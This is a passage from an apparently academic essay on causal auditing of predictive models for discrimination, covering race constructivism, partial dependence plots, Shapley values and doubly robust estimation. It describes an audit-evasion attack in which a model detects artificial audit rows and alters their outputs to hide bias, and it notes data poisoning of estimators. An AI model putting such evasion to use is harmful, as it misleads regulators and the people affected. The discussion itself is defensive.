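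The best reason to believe this is that it explains why discrimination is distinctively wrong. If race were only a physical or genealogical trait, rejecting an applicant for her race would be like rejecting her for her shoe size, which is irrational and unkind but nothing more. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think discrimination is distinctively wrong because of the social meaning of the category. If they are right, a graph that reduces race to a trait leaves out what makes racial discrimination wrong. More data can't answer this objection, because the objection is about what the nodes in the graph represent.

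Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly conclude that social categories often can't support counterfactual claims about individuals. In their example, a lender's algorithm denies a mortgage to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000. The claim that she would have received the loan with an income of $60,000 is fairly clear. The claim that she would have received it if she were not Latina depends on which other facts about her stay the same, and different choices can give contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask people who make such claims to state their choices and value judgments openly.

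Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceived race doesn't avoid the problem either, because people's perceptions of race and of other relevant features often partly constitute each other. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, discusses their example of a prosecutor reading an arrest file from Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. A Black arrestee there seems expected to the prosecutor and a white arrestee unexpected, so two files that differ only in stated race may seem to differ in other ways too.

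Suppose T is an applicant's neighbourhood and the objection is right that neighbourhood partly makes up race, Z. The formula doesn't need the link from race to neighbourhood to be causal, but the objection still puts two of its conditions in doubt. The back-door criterion forbids adjusting for anything that T affects, and setting T would partly change Z. Adjusting for race could then remove some of the neighbourhood's own influence, much as adjusting for a mediator would. The formula also assumes that the group averages E[O | t, z] stay the same after the intervention. Those averages come from a society in which neighbourhood helps to define race, and they may not hold in a society where everyone lives in the same kind of neighbourhood.

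This objection matters little when T is an input field and O is a score, because changing the postcode on one application doesn't change what race means, and the model still returns the same score for the same inputs. It matters much more when the question is about real outcomes (Y) after moving a whole population.

Leavitt answers the constructivists most directly. He separates membership in a racial category, which depends on actual or presumed descent, from the traits that tend to go with it. A white arrestee in Brownsville is unusual, but he is still white. If Z records membership in this sense, setting someone's neighbourhood does not change Z, and the back-door problem does not arise.

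Leavitt also denies that an effect of race must be defined with everything else held equal. One study of French hiring compared Senegalese Muslims with Senegalese Christians to separate religion from origin. Leavitt points out that the public debate is mostly about Muslims of Maghrebi (North African) origin and Christians of European origin, who differ in many ways. He defines a family of effects, ranging from one that holds all other traits fixed to one that lets them vary with race. The choice can change the result. When he reanalyzed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, he found no detectable preference among Hispanic voters for Hispanic candidates when other traits were equal, but a positive preference when those traits varied with ethnicity.

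This seems to be a good answer to the claim that effects of race are undefined, but it doesn't show that group averages would stay the same after a large social change. A constructivist could reply that people don't discriminate on the basis of descent alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would prefer diagrams that show which features make up a group, and would ask how the group's social meaning would change if those features changed. The remaining disagreement is largely about what "race" should refer to, and auditors will probably have to choose and defend a definition.

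### Whether the recorded category is detailed enough

Even with a clear definition, an auditor can only adjust for the categories in her data, and these are often coarse. Madras and colleagues, for example, used a White/non-White coding.

Suppose a population has 200 white people and 200 people recorded as non-white. The non-white category combines two groups of 100 with different histories. The average score is 60 among white people, 40 in the first non-white group and 60 in the second. T has no effect on anyone's score, but 80 percent of the first group have T = 1, compared with 20 percent of the second. Among people recorded as non-white, the average score is therefore 44 for those with T = 1 and 56 for those with T = 0, while there is no gap among white people. Adjusting for the recorded category averages these two gaps, so the auditor would wrongly report that T lowers scores by 6 points.

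Adjusting for a coarse category can leave what epidemiologists call residual confounding. A coarse category is enough only if the finer groups within it have the same average outcome at each value of T or have T = 1 equally often. A similar problem occurs when the data record the wrong version of race. If employers reacted to how an applicant looked but the lender recorded how she described herself, adjusting for the lender's record leaves some confounding among people whose two classifications differ.

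Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer people in each cell. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard fairness metrics often flag what is essentially noise as a violation in small intersectional groups. He proposes adapting tests to group size and reporting the smallest disparity they could detect. Adjusted estimates are also noisy when cells are small, as with the insurer's 24 male smokers.

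If the data have no finer categories, the auditor can still estimate how large the error might be. When a category combines two groups and T has the same effect in both, the false gap within it is the difference between the groups' average scores times the difference in one group's share between people with T = 1 and people with T = 0. In the example, that is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. If she had good reason to think the groups' scores differ by no more than 5 points, the false gap would be at most 3 points within the category and 1.5 points in the whole population.

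## Changing a model's input and changing the person it describes

When the treatment T is a feature of a person, such as her income or whether she smokes, E[O | do(T = t)] is ambiguous. Write f for the model and X for its other inputs. Write X_t and Y_t for the values that those inputs and the real outcome would take if the person's feature really were t. An auditor might then mean any of these:

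- E[f(t, X)], the average output if someone types t into the field for T and leaves the other fields alone.
- E[f(t, X_t)], the average output if the person's real feature becomes t, her other features respond, and the model receives the new values.
- E[Y_t], the average real outcome after that same change in the person.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example of how different changing a model's input can be from changing the person it describes. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Her glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast does not affect who has it.

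Suppose a model returns the correct probability of diabetes given a patient's glucose and the carbohydrate she ate at breakfast. For a patient with a glucose of 129 who ate 60 grams, it returns 15 percent. If an auditor changes the 60 to 110 and leaves glucose at 129, the output falls below 0.01 percent, because the larger breakfast is enough to explain the glucose reading without diabetes. But if the patient had really eaten 110 grams, her glucose would also have been 20 points higher. The model would still have returned 15 percent, and her chance of having diabetes would not have changed.

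So changing the breakfast field has a very large effect on the output, while eating breakfast has no effect on the output or the disease. This is not a flaw in the model, because it needs the breakfast field to interpret the glucose reading.

### Overwriting an input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a person's true features from the values entered in the model. In ordinary use the two agree. An auditor who overwrites one entry breaks the agreement for that entry only, so the other entries keep the joint distribution they have in the population. The adjustment formula then applies with the other entries X in the place of Z:

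E[O | do(T = t)] = Σ_x E[O | t, x] P(x) = Σ_x f(t, x) P(x) = E[f(t, X)]

The first step is valid because sex, or any other common cause of the true features, can affect the output only through the entries, and adjusting for X blocks those paths. The second step is valid because the model always returns f(t, x) for the entries t and x. We need no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the entries determine the output. The auditor doesn't need overlap, since she can run the model on any combination of values. She doesn't need to know anyone's protected attribute either, unless the model takes it as an input.

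The weights are the population shares P(x). If we replace them with P(x | t), we condition instead of overwriting, and Janzing and colleagues show what can go wrong with conditioning. Their model has two yes/no inputs and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 1 in half the population and 0 in the other half. The table gives the average output for each value of the second input, which the model doesn't use.

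| | Second input is 1 | Second input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the second input | 1 | 0 |
| Overwriting the second input | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Conditioning makes the unused input appear to control the output completely, because everyone whose second input is 1 also has a first input of 1.

The choice between conditioning and overwriting matters for SHAP, a popular software package that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. To calculate them, one reveals a person's inputs one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages the changes over all possible orders. For a person with both inputs equal to 1, the output is 1 and the population average is 1/2, so the inputs share a credit of 1/2. With conditioning, whichever input comes first gets the whole 1/2, so each gets 1/4 on average. With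 overwriting, the first input gets 1/2 and the unused input gets nothing.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it by conditioning and treated overwriting as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that overwriting is the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse. In their experiments on linear models, including some built from smartphone sensor data, overwriting came much closer to the correct credit. But they took the correct credit for an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what overwriting gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the choice of definition matters in practice, but they can't show which definition is right. The argument from the two-input example is stronger, because an auditor who wants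 to know whether a model uses a field should not be told that it does when it doesn't.

The smoking example shows the opposite mistake, which is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world. Suppose the insurer trains an unaware model, one without sex as an input, using only smoking status. It returns 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers, so overwriting the field changes the output by 0.053 for every customer. That describes the model correctly, but the effect of smoking on claims is 0.016 if sex is the only confounder. The model's output for smokers is high partly because most smokers in the data are women.

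If a customer quit smoking, her price would fall by the full 0.053, but her expected claims would fall by much less. In the model that takes both sex and smoking as inputs, changing the smoking field would change the average output by 0.016, although the insurer trained both models on the same customers.

### A treatment that is not an input field

The effect of a treatment on a model's output can be confounded when the treatment is not an entry in the model's input, because an auditor cannot overwrite it. In an invented example, a hospital's model takes a chest X-ray and returns a risk score O. The treatment T is the type of scanner, portable or fixed, and Z is the patient's age group. Half the patients are old. Staff use the portable scanner for 80 percent of old patients and 20 percent of young ones.

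| Average risk score | Portable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Old patients | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Young patients | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All patients, as observed | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| All patients, adjusted for age | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The observed gap is 0.22, but 80 percent of the patients with portable scans are old, compared with 20 percent of those with fixed scans. The adjustment formula gives each age group half the weight in both columns, and the gap falls to 0.10. If age is the only confounder, moving every patient from the fixed scanner to the portable one would raise the average score by 0.10 without changing anyone's health.

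The model's inputs are pixels, and both age and the scanner influence them. Janzing and colleagues' result still holds for each pixel, but an auditor learns nothing useful about scanners by overwriting one pixel. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) make this point about image models generally in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. The features people can interpret are properties of the whole image, and unrecorded factors can confound their relationship with the predictions.

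There is good evidence that image models pick up both kinds of information. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* found that neural networks could tell portable X-rays from one hospital's inpatient wards from those from its emergency department with 100 percent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common in one department than in the other, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the scanner. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* found that networks could predict fractures, patients' traits and details of hospital procedure from the pixels.

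Age can help a model in the same way. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) erased demographic information from chest X-ray models, which made them less accurate at detecting disease. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar ages. Patients with an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs were about five years older on average than patients without, which probably explains why age information had helped the models.

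Adjusting for age might not be enough in a real hospital, because staff also tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move. Illness would then open another back-door path, and some of the 0.10 would come from illness rather than the scanner. One alternative is to edit the image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses generative models to produce a version of a patient's X-ray with, for example, a different viewing angle. An auditor with a similar generator for scanner types could compare the model's scores for both versions of each image without knowing who gets which scanner. But this works only if the generator changes nothing else, and the researchers had to allow for cases where their models accidentally changed the viewing angle while editing another attribute.

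### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot is a graph of E[f(t, X)] against t. Jerome Friedman proposed it in 2001 as a way to interpret complicated models. To draw one, an analyst sets the column for T to a single value in every row of a data set, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs, then repeats this for other values of T.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes the plot as showing what a model would predict on average if a feature had the same value for everyone, and warns that it shows association, not cause and effect. Both statements are right because the first is about the model and the second is about patients. In one of the guide's examples, a model's predicted risk of heart disease rises with ST depression, a dip in the heart's electrical trace. ST depression is a sign of heart disease, so changing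 its value in the model's input changes the prediction, but altering the trace itself would not make anyone healthier.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out when the plot does give the effect on the real outcome. They noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's adjustment formula. Compare

E[f(t, X)] = Σ_x f(t, x) P(x)

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_x E[Y | t, x] P(x)

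The right-hand sides agree if f(t, x) equals E[Y | t, x], which requires a model that predicts well. The second line is valid if the other inputs X satisfy the back-door criterion, which includes the condition that none of them is an effect of T. Zhao and Hastie stress that checking this criterion takes subject knowledge, and that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect it.

Zhao and Hastie's main example uses data on 506 areas around Boston, with air pollution as the treatment and the median house price as the outcome. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other predictors, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those predictors block the back-door paths. Plots from three kinds of model suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, and then drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding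 that the data don't capture. One of the other predictors is the percentage of Black residents, so the plots adjust for a protected attribute. If race influenced both where pollution went and what houses cost, a model trained without that column could give a misleading plot of pollution's effect.

The condition about effects of T is easy to overlook. In the same data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, which is Zhao and Hastie's estimate of the total effect of distance. But when they changed only the distance field, predicted prices fell with distance. This is their estimate of the direct effect, which leaves out the effect distance probably has through other predictors, such as crime. An auditor who read the plot as the total effect would get the sign wrong.

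Different models can also give different plots. When Zhao and Hastie estimated how a car's acceleration affects its fuel economy, the effect was small and its direction differed between models. Each plot could accurately describe its own model even though the plots could not all be right about cars.

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, distinguishes "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". The assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically for the machine, because its output is f(t, X) by definition, but it has to be justified for the real outcome.

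### Impossible inputs and hidden reliance

Overwriting a column can create rows that describe people who do not exist. For example, an insurer that drew a partial dependence plot for education would have to run its model on men with degrees from a girls' college. The height of the plot would then depend partly on how the model extrapolates to customers the insurer will never have. If the other inputs are closely related to T, many of the rows behind the plot might describe such people.

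*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested how serious this is by turning explanations into predictors and checking how well they reproduced the model's outputs. Across 13 real and 9 artificial data sets, the choice of explanation method mattered less than how strongly the inputs depended on one another. The researchers excluded another real data set because partial dependence did so much worse there than predicting the model's average output that this one result dominated the overall averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real case of the failure they were warning about.

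One response is to average over people whose T is already close to the chosen value. Accumulated local effects plots do this by adding up the effects of small changes in T. For a yes/no input such as smoking, the method averages the effect over people whose value is "no". In the insurer's model with sex and smoking as inputs, that gives 0.013, the effect among non-smokers, whereas partial dependence gives 0.016. Zhao shows that the average over non-smokers equals a direct effect in the whole population only if nothing confounds T with the other inputs. That assumption fails here because sex influences smoking.

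Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on a feature can exploit the impossible rows. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, replace a model with one that behaves identically on realistic rows and differently on artificial ones. They train a classifier to tell the two apart. If λ is the share of overwritten rows that the classifier flags as artificial, ρ is the average output on the rest, and γ is the output that the attacker chooses for the flagged rows, the height of the plot is

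(1 − λ)ρ + λγ

Suppose an insurer charges women $120 and men $100 on average, and wants the auditor's plot to show $100 for both. When the auditor sets sex to female in every row, 40 percent of the rows look artificial and the other 60 percent have an average price of $120. The insurer sets the price for the artificial-looking rows to γ = (100 − 0.6 × 120) / 0.4 = 70. The plot then shows $100 for women, although real women still pay $120 on average.

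Xin and colleagues tried this on car insurance data and on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could hide discriminatory behaviour while leaving nearly all of the original predictions unchanged. This matters in practice because the association of US insurance regulators expects insurers with tree-based models to supply plots of how each predictor relates to the target.

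The attack barely changes real customers' scores, though. An auditor who applies the adjustment formula only to recorded scores where overlap holds uses no artificial rows and would still see the gap. So overlap is worth checking even for a model that can score any input.

A plot can also look neutral without any attack if a feature raises one group's scores and lowers another's by the same amount, because the average curve is then flat. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends also drawing a curve for each individual, or separate plots for different values of a second feature. Both take little computation, and an auditor can use the protected attribute as the second feature if she has it.

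### Inputs that respond to the treatment

Partial dependence also ignores any change that T causes in the other inputs. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, illustrate the problem with parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, generated by the equations

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the second equation exactly, so it returns F − P². If an analyst raises the income field from 0 to 1 and leaves the funding field alone, the output falls by 1. But if parents' real income rises from 0 to 1, school funding also rises by 2, so the output rises by 1.

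Loftus and colleagues solve this by adding a causal model of the inputs. For each value of T, the analyst uses the causal model to work out how the other inputs would respond, runs the predictive model on the result and averages the outputs. They call the graph of these averages, E[f(t, X_t)], a total dependence plot. They also prove that ordinary partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effect of T on the output while every other input keeps the value it already had. They note that keeping the other inputs fixed may not make sense when inputs are partly made up of one another, as a country's population, its GDP and its GDP per person are. If constructivists are right about race, a plot that changes neighbourhood and keeps race fixed might not make sense for the same reason.

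In the salary example, they also trained a random forest, a flexible type of model, on data from the equations. Its output rose with the income field when funding stayed fixed, although the true direct effect of income is negative. The forest probably used income partly in place of funding, or the reverse, because the two are so closely related. Its partial dependence plot described the forest correctly but would have misled an analyst who wanted to learn about salaries.

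The method requires someone to supply the causal model. Zhao gives a small example in which data on the inputs cannot determine that model. Two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and are statistically independent, and the model returns the second. If a separate coin toss determines each input, changing the first does not affect the output. If the second input is instead the first multiplied by a hidden coin toss, the data on the two inputs would look the same, but changing the real value of the first would flip every person's output.

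Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the results under several plausible causal models and showing the range. This seems sensible for an audit, where people may well disagree about which causal model is right.

A total dependence plot still describes the model's output, so it doesn't remove confounding that the model learned from its training data. For the unaware insurer, whose model's only input is smoking, it would show the same 0.053 gap as before.

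Similar ideas appear in methods that divide credit for a prediction among features. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, considers a gene that makes people more likely to smoke and a cancer model that uses smoking but not the gene. Overwriting the gene's value in the input gives the gene no credit. Basu thinks this is the right answer to "why did the model predict cancer?" but not to "what caused the model to predict cancer?", since a person with a different gene might not have smoked. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) calculates credit from interventions on the real features. In its test, a feature that influenced the outcome only through other features got no credit from overwriting but some from the interventional method.

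A discrimination audit can check whether a lender's model uses an applicant's schooling as an input, or whether her schooling changes her score. A model without a schooling field could pass the first check and still give the same person a very different score if her schooling had been different, because schooling can affect her income, which the model uses.

### Importance in a causal context

Martin and Haufe used their breakfast example to criticise Shapley values that rely on conditioning. These give carbohydrate a negative importance for diabetes, as if a large breakfast protected people from the disease. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider, so conditioning on it creates an association between the two. They argue that no method using only observational data can reliably remove this kind of error, since colliders generally cannot be identified from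 such data.

Their alternative, cc-Shapley, intervenes on the other features instead of conditioning on them. The importance of a feature X_j alongside a set of other features S becomes

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the method averages this over all the sets S, as Shapley values normally do. In the example, setting glucose by intervention cuts the arrows from breakfast and diabetes into glucose. Breakfast and diabetes are then independent, and breakfast gets zero importance. In tests on several artificial data sets and a real one, some associations similarly disappeared or reversed. The method requires a causal graph of all the features, and Martin and Haufe assume that there are no hidden confounders.

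A feature can have zero importance in this sense and still make a model more accurate. Without the breakfast field, a model would diagnose diabetes less accurately, because it could not tell a high glucose reading caused by food from one caused by disease. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the zero that the model doesn't use breakfast.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, deal with this kind of confusion by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. It could mean that:

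- the model's output never changes when only that feature's value changes;
- the feature is statistically independent of the outcome, either alone or once the other features are known;
- leaving the feature out would not make the best available predictions worse; or
- intervening on the feature would not change the outcome.

Breakfast is causally irrelevant to diabetes and, when considered alone, statistically independent of it, but it is relevant in all the other senses. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't swap methods or benchmark them against each other unless the methods target the same sense of irrelevance.

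They apply the same scheme to fairness, treating each criterion as a claim that a protected attribute is irrelevant in some sense. The unaware insurer's model makes sex irrelevant in the first sense because it has no field for sex. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires the output to be statistically independent of sex. The model fails that test, with an average output of 0.203 for women and 0.180 for men, because women in the data are more likely to smoke.

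## Estimating the interventional expectation from data

When T is a field in a model's input, an auditor can compute E[O | do(T = t)] by running the model. When T is something else, such as a type of scanner, or when she wants to know about a real outcome, she has to estimate the interventional expectation from records. Three common estimators all need the conditions behind the adjustment formula. They use Z, so she can't apply them without knowing people's protected attributes. The formulas below use O but also work for a real outcome Y, which in the smoker example is whether a customer makes a claim.

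### Averaging an outcome model

Standardisation follows the adjustment formula directly:

1. Fit a model m(t, z) that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the protected attribute.
2. For each of the n people in the data, whatever treatment they had, predict the outcome at T = t and their own value of Z.
3. Average the predictions.

In symbols, the estimate is (1/n) Σ_i m(t, Z_i). For the smoker table, the model consists of the four claim rates. It predicts 0.241 for all 264 women and 0.167 for all 325 men, and the average of these predictions over everyone is 0.200.

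The auditor doesn't need to know why some people smoke, but the estimate is only as accurate as the outcome model. That model has to use the records of 24 men who smoke to predict what 301 non-smoking men would have claimed if they had smoked.

### Weighting by the inverse probability of treatment

Weighting uses only the people who had T = t and makes them stand in for everyone else. Write e_t(z) for the probability that someone in group z has T = t. The estimate is

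(1/n) Σ_{i: T_i = t} O_i / e_t(Z_i)

The probability of smoking is 133/264 for women and 24/325 for men. A woman who smokes therefore gets a weight of 1.98, so she represents herself and about one non-smoking woman. A man who smokes gets a weight of 13.5. The weighted number of claims is 32 × 1.98 + 4 × 13.5 = 117.7, and dividing by 589 gives 0.200 again. The two methods agree exactly because both use the four cells of the table without simplifying them. They can differ when the auditor has too many variables to tabulate and has to use simpler models.

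The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few claims. The four claims by men are 11 percent of the smokers' claims but 46 percent of the weighted total. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. Here it is about 70, although there are 157 smokers.

If each customer makes at most one claim, the standard error of the adjusted smoker rate is 0.045. It would be 0.032 if the smokers had the same sex mix as all customers. The estimated effect of smoking is 0.016 with a standard error of 0.049, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.11. We can't tell from these data whether smoking raises claims.

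Weighting requires no model of the outcome, but it is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Estimating men's smoking probability at 5 percent instead of 7.4 percent would raise the weight on each man who smokes from about 13.5 to 20.

### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

(1/n) Σ_i [ m(t, Z_i) + 1(T_i = t) (O_i − m(t, Z_i)) / e_t(Z_i) ]

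Here 1(T_i = t) is 1 for people with T = t and 0 for everyone else. The correction is the weighted average of the model's errors among people whose outcome at T = t was observed.

Suppose the outcome model ignores sex and predicts 0.229 for every smoker. Women who smoke then made 1.5 more claims in total than predicted, and men who smoke made 1.5 fewer. The weighted errors add up to 1.5 × 1.98 − 1.5 × 13.5 ≈ −17.4, or −0.029 per customer. Adding this to 0.229 gives 0.200, which corrects the model's error. The table shows the estimates when either or both parts of the estimator ignore sex.

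| Outcome model | Smoking probabilities | Estimated smoker rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | Use sex | 0.200 |
| Ignores sex | Use sex | 0.200 |
| Uses sex | Ignore sex | 0.200 |
| Ignores sex | Ignore sex | 0.229 |

One wrong model does no harm, but two wrong models do. More exactly, if hats mark the fitted models, the systematic error is the population average of

(m̂(t, Z) − m(t, Z)) × (1 − e_t(Z) / ê_t(Z))

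Each factor is the error of one model, so the product is zero if either model is right and small if both are nearly right. This matters most with machine learning, because flexible models smooth their predictions to reduce noise, which leaves some systematic error. Standardisation and weighting pass that error directly to the estimate. For this reason, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues advise against plain weighting with generic machine-learning models in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025).

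Flexible models cause a second problem if the same records serve to fit the models and to compute the correction. A model that had memorised every customer's claims would have no errors on those customers, so the correction would be zero, however bad the model was for anyone else. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Split the records at random into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, fit both models on the other four.
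3. Compute the bracketed term for each person in the part, using models that have never seen that person's record.
4. Average the terms over everyone. Their spread gives the standard error.

Ahrens and colleagues isolate the effect of cross-fitting in a simulation of a related problem, estimation with instrumental variables (variables that affect the treatment but influence the outcome only through it). The data had 200 candidate instruments, 1,000 records and a true effect of zero. Without cross-fitting, an estimator built on boosted trees averaged 0.37, and its 95 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value. With cross-fitting, it averaged −0.02, and the intervals contained the true value 96 percent of the time.

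The method still needs fairly accurate models. A common benchmark is that each model's error should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that the product of the two shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf algorithms may not meet this benchmark, and that equally reasonable choices of algorithm sometimes lead to different conclusions. An auditor should therefore report results from several algorithms. These problems are minor when Z is a single yes/no attribute, but they matter when she also has to adjust for region, age and income.

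Double robustness protects against errors in either of the two models, but not against hidden confounders, missing overlap, or bad records. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, asks how far someone could move a doubly robust estimate by adding a few plausible records. In his simulated example, where the true effect was 0.5, adding four records turned the estimate negative, even when he refitted the models each time.

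Records with large weights are the most useful to an attacker. Adding two female smokers with claims to the insurer's data would raise the adjusted effect of smoking from 0.016 to 0.021. Adding two male smokers with claims instead would raise it to 0.051.

### Remedies for weak overlap

Analysts can handle large weights in several ways, most of which change the quantity being estimated. The table shows four methods applied to the effect of smoking on claims.

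| Method | Effect | Standard error | Whose effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | 0.016 | 0.049 | All customers |
| Truncation at 10% | 0.022 | 0.046 | All customers, with some bias |
| Trimming at 10% | 0.027 | 0.052 | Women only |
| Overlap weights | 0.022 | 0.043 | A population that is 75% women |

*Truncation* caps the weights. Raising men's smoking probability from 7.4 to 10 percent cuts the weight of a man who smokes from 13.5 to 10. The target is still the average over all customers, but the estimate now underweights men.

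*Trimming* removes people whose probability of treatment is too close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 10 percent, it removes every man in the data, including the 301 who don't smoke, and the estimate becomes the effect among women. With a threshold of 5 percent, it removes nobody. Liu and colleagues generally consider thresholds between 5 and 20 percent, and acknowledge that the literature has no clear quantitative rule for choosing one. Removing people is a serious drawback in a discrimination audit, because they may be the group the audit is about.

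*Overlap weights* estimate the effect in a population that emphasises people who could plausibly have had either treatment. They weight each group's effect by its size times e(z)(1 − e(z)), where e(z) is the propensity score. The factor e(z)(1 − e(z)) is largest when e(z) is one half. The method needs no threshold, but its estimate describes a population that the auditor did not choose. Liu and colleagues warn that when overlap is very limited, this estimate can differ substantially from the effect in the whole population.

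These methods do make inference more reliable. Liu and colleagues simulated data sets of 2,000 people with poor overlap. Even with a correct model of treatment, the confidence intervals for the usual average effects did not reach their nominal 95 percent coverage. The intervals for the trimmed, truncated and reweighted versions did, each for its own target. In the insurer's case, though, the gain in precision is small, and trimming reduces precision, because the insurer has few records.

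The fourth remedy is to *extrapolate* with a model. Suppose the insurer runs a linear regression of claims on smoking and sex, with one coefficient for each. This assumes that smoking has the same effect on both sexes, so the women's records help to estimate claims for men who smoke. The smoking coefficient is 0.022, the same as with overlap weights, because least squares weights each sex's effect in the same way. This coefficient estimates the effect for all customers if the assumption is true, but otherwise it is the effect in a population that is three-quarters women, and the regression output would not show this.

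The right remedy for limited overlap depends on how the target population was chosen. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) argues that when science or policy has already fixed the target population, limited overlap is not by itself a reason to replace it. The paper still estimates the effect in the whole population, using polynomials to extrapolate. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) also keeps the original target, but quantifies the uncertainty from regions with little overlap. In its simulations, the doubly robust estimator had wide confidence intervals that fluctuated around the true effect, while the trimmed version drifted away from the true effect as overlap got worse.

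An auditor who has to report on all of a lender's applicants is usually in this position. She should probably report the full-population estimate with its wide interval, then add a trimmed or reweighted estimate and say clearly which applicants it describes.

### When the usual conditions fail

Cai and colleagues proved a general condition for extrapolation in 2025. Suppose an analyst lists every combination of treatment process and outcome distribution that she considers possible. The data determine the average effect if and only if no two combinations on the list would produce the same data but imply different average outcomes. Without assumptions, the list always contains pairs that violate this condition. Exchangeability and overlap rule out enough combinations to satisfy it, but other assumptions can too.

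The interventional expectation can sometimes be estimated when exchangeability holds but overlap holds in only part of the population. Suppose a lender offers a repayment holiday only to borrowers under 40, and age is the only confounder. If the average outcomes with and without the holiday are polynomial functions of age, the curves for younger borrowers determine the curves for borrowers over 40. This doesn't work for sex, which has too few values to extrapolate a curve, so the analyst can't use results for women to estimate results for men without assuming some link between them.

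The other case keeps overlap but drops exchangeability, so hidden confounders may be present. When everyone's probability of treatment is between 10 and 90 percent, two outcome distributions can produce the same data only if the ratio of their densities stays between 1/9 and 9 everywhere. For two different normal distributions, the ratio always falls outside this range far enough out in the tails. So if the analyst knows that outcomes are normal, the data determine the average effect.

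The theorem is surprising, but I doubt auditors can rely on it, because the answer depends on the shape of the extreme tails, where there are few records. It also doesn't help with a yes/no outcome such as an insurance claim. Claim rates of 20 and 30 percent give ratios of 0.67 for claims and 1.14 for no claims, which are well within the limits, so the data could fit both.

Even where the theorems apply, estimation may need a lot of data. In the case with partial overlap, the number of records that Cai and colleagues' guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many records, compared with 4 times for an ordinary average.

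### Dropping Z, or regressing it out, is not adjustment

Averaging over the protected attribute gives the interventional expectation. People often want to remove the attribute from the data instead, but neither of the two ways to do this gives the same quantity. The table shows the predicted claim rate for a smoker under each approach.

| What the insurer does with sex | Woman who smokes | Man who smokes |
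|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as an input | 0.241 | 0.167 |
| Drops it | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Regresses it out of smoking, then fits a straight line | 0.201 | 0.210 |
| Regresses it out of smoking, then fits a flexible model | 0.241 | 0.167 |
| Averages over it (adjustment) | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Dropping sex gives the unaware model, whose rate for smokers still reflects the fact that most of them are women.

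Regressing sex out means subtracting from each person's smoking status (1 or 0) the share of smokers among people of the same sex. A woman who smokes gets 1 − 0.504 = 0.496, and a man who smokes gets 1 − 0.074 = 0.926. Non-smokers get −0.504 if they are women and −0.074 if they are men. The new feature is uncorrelated with sex.

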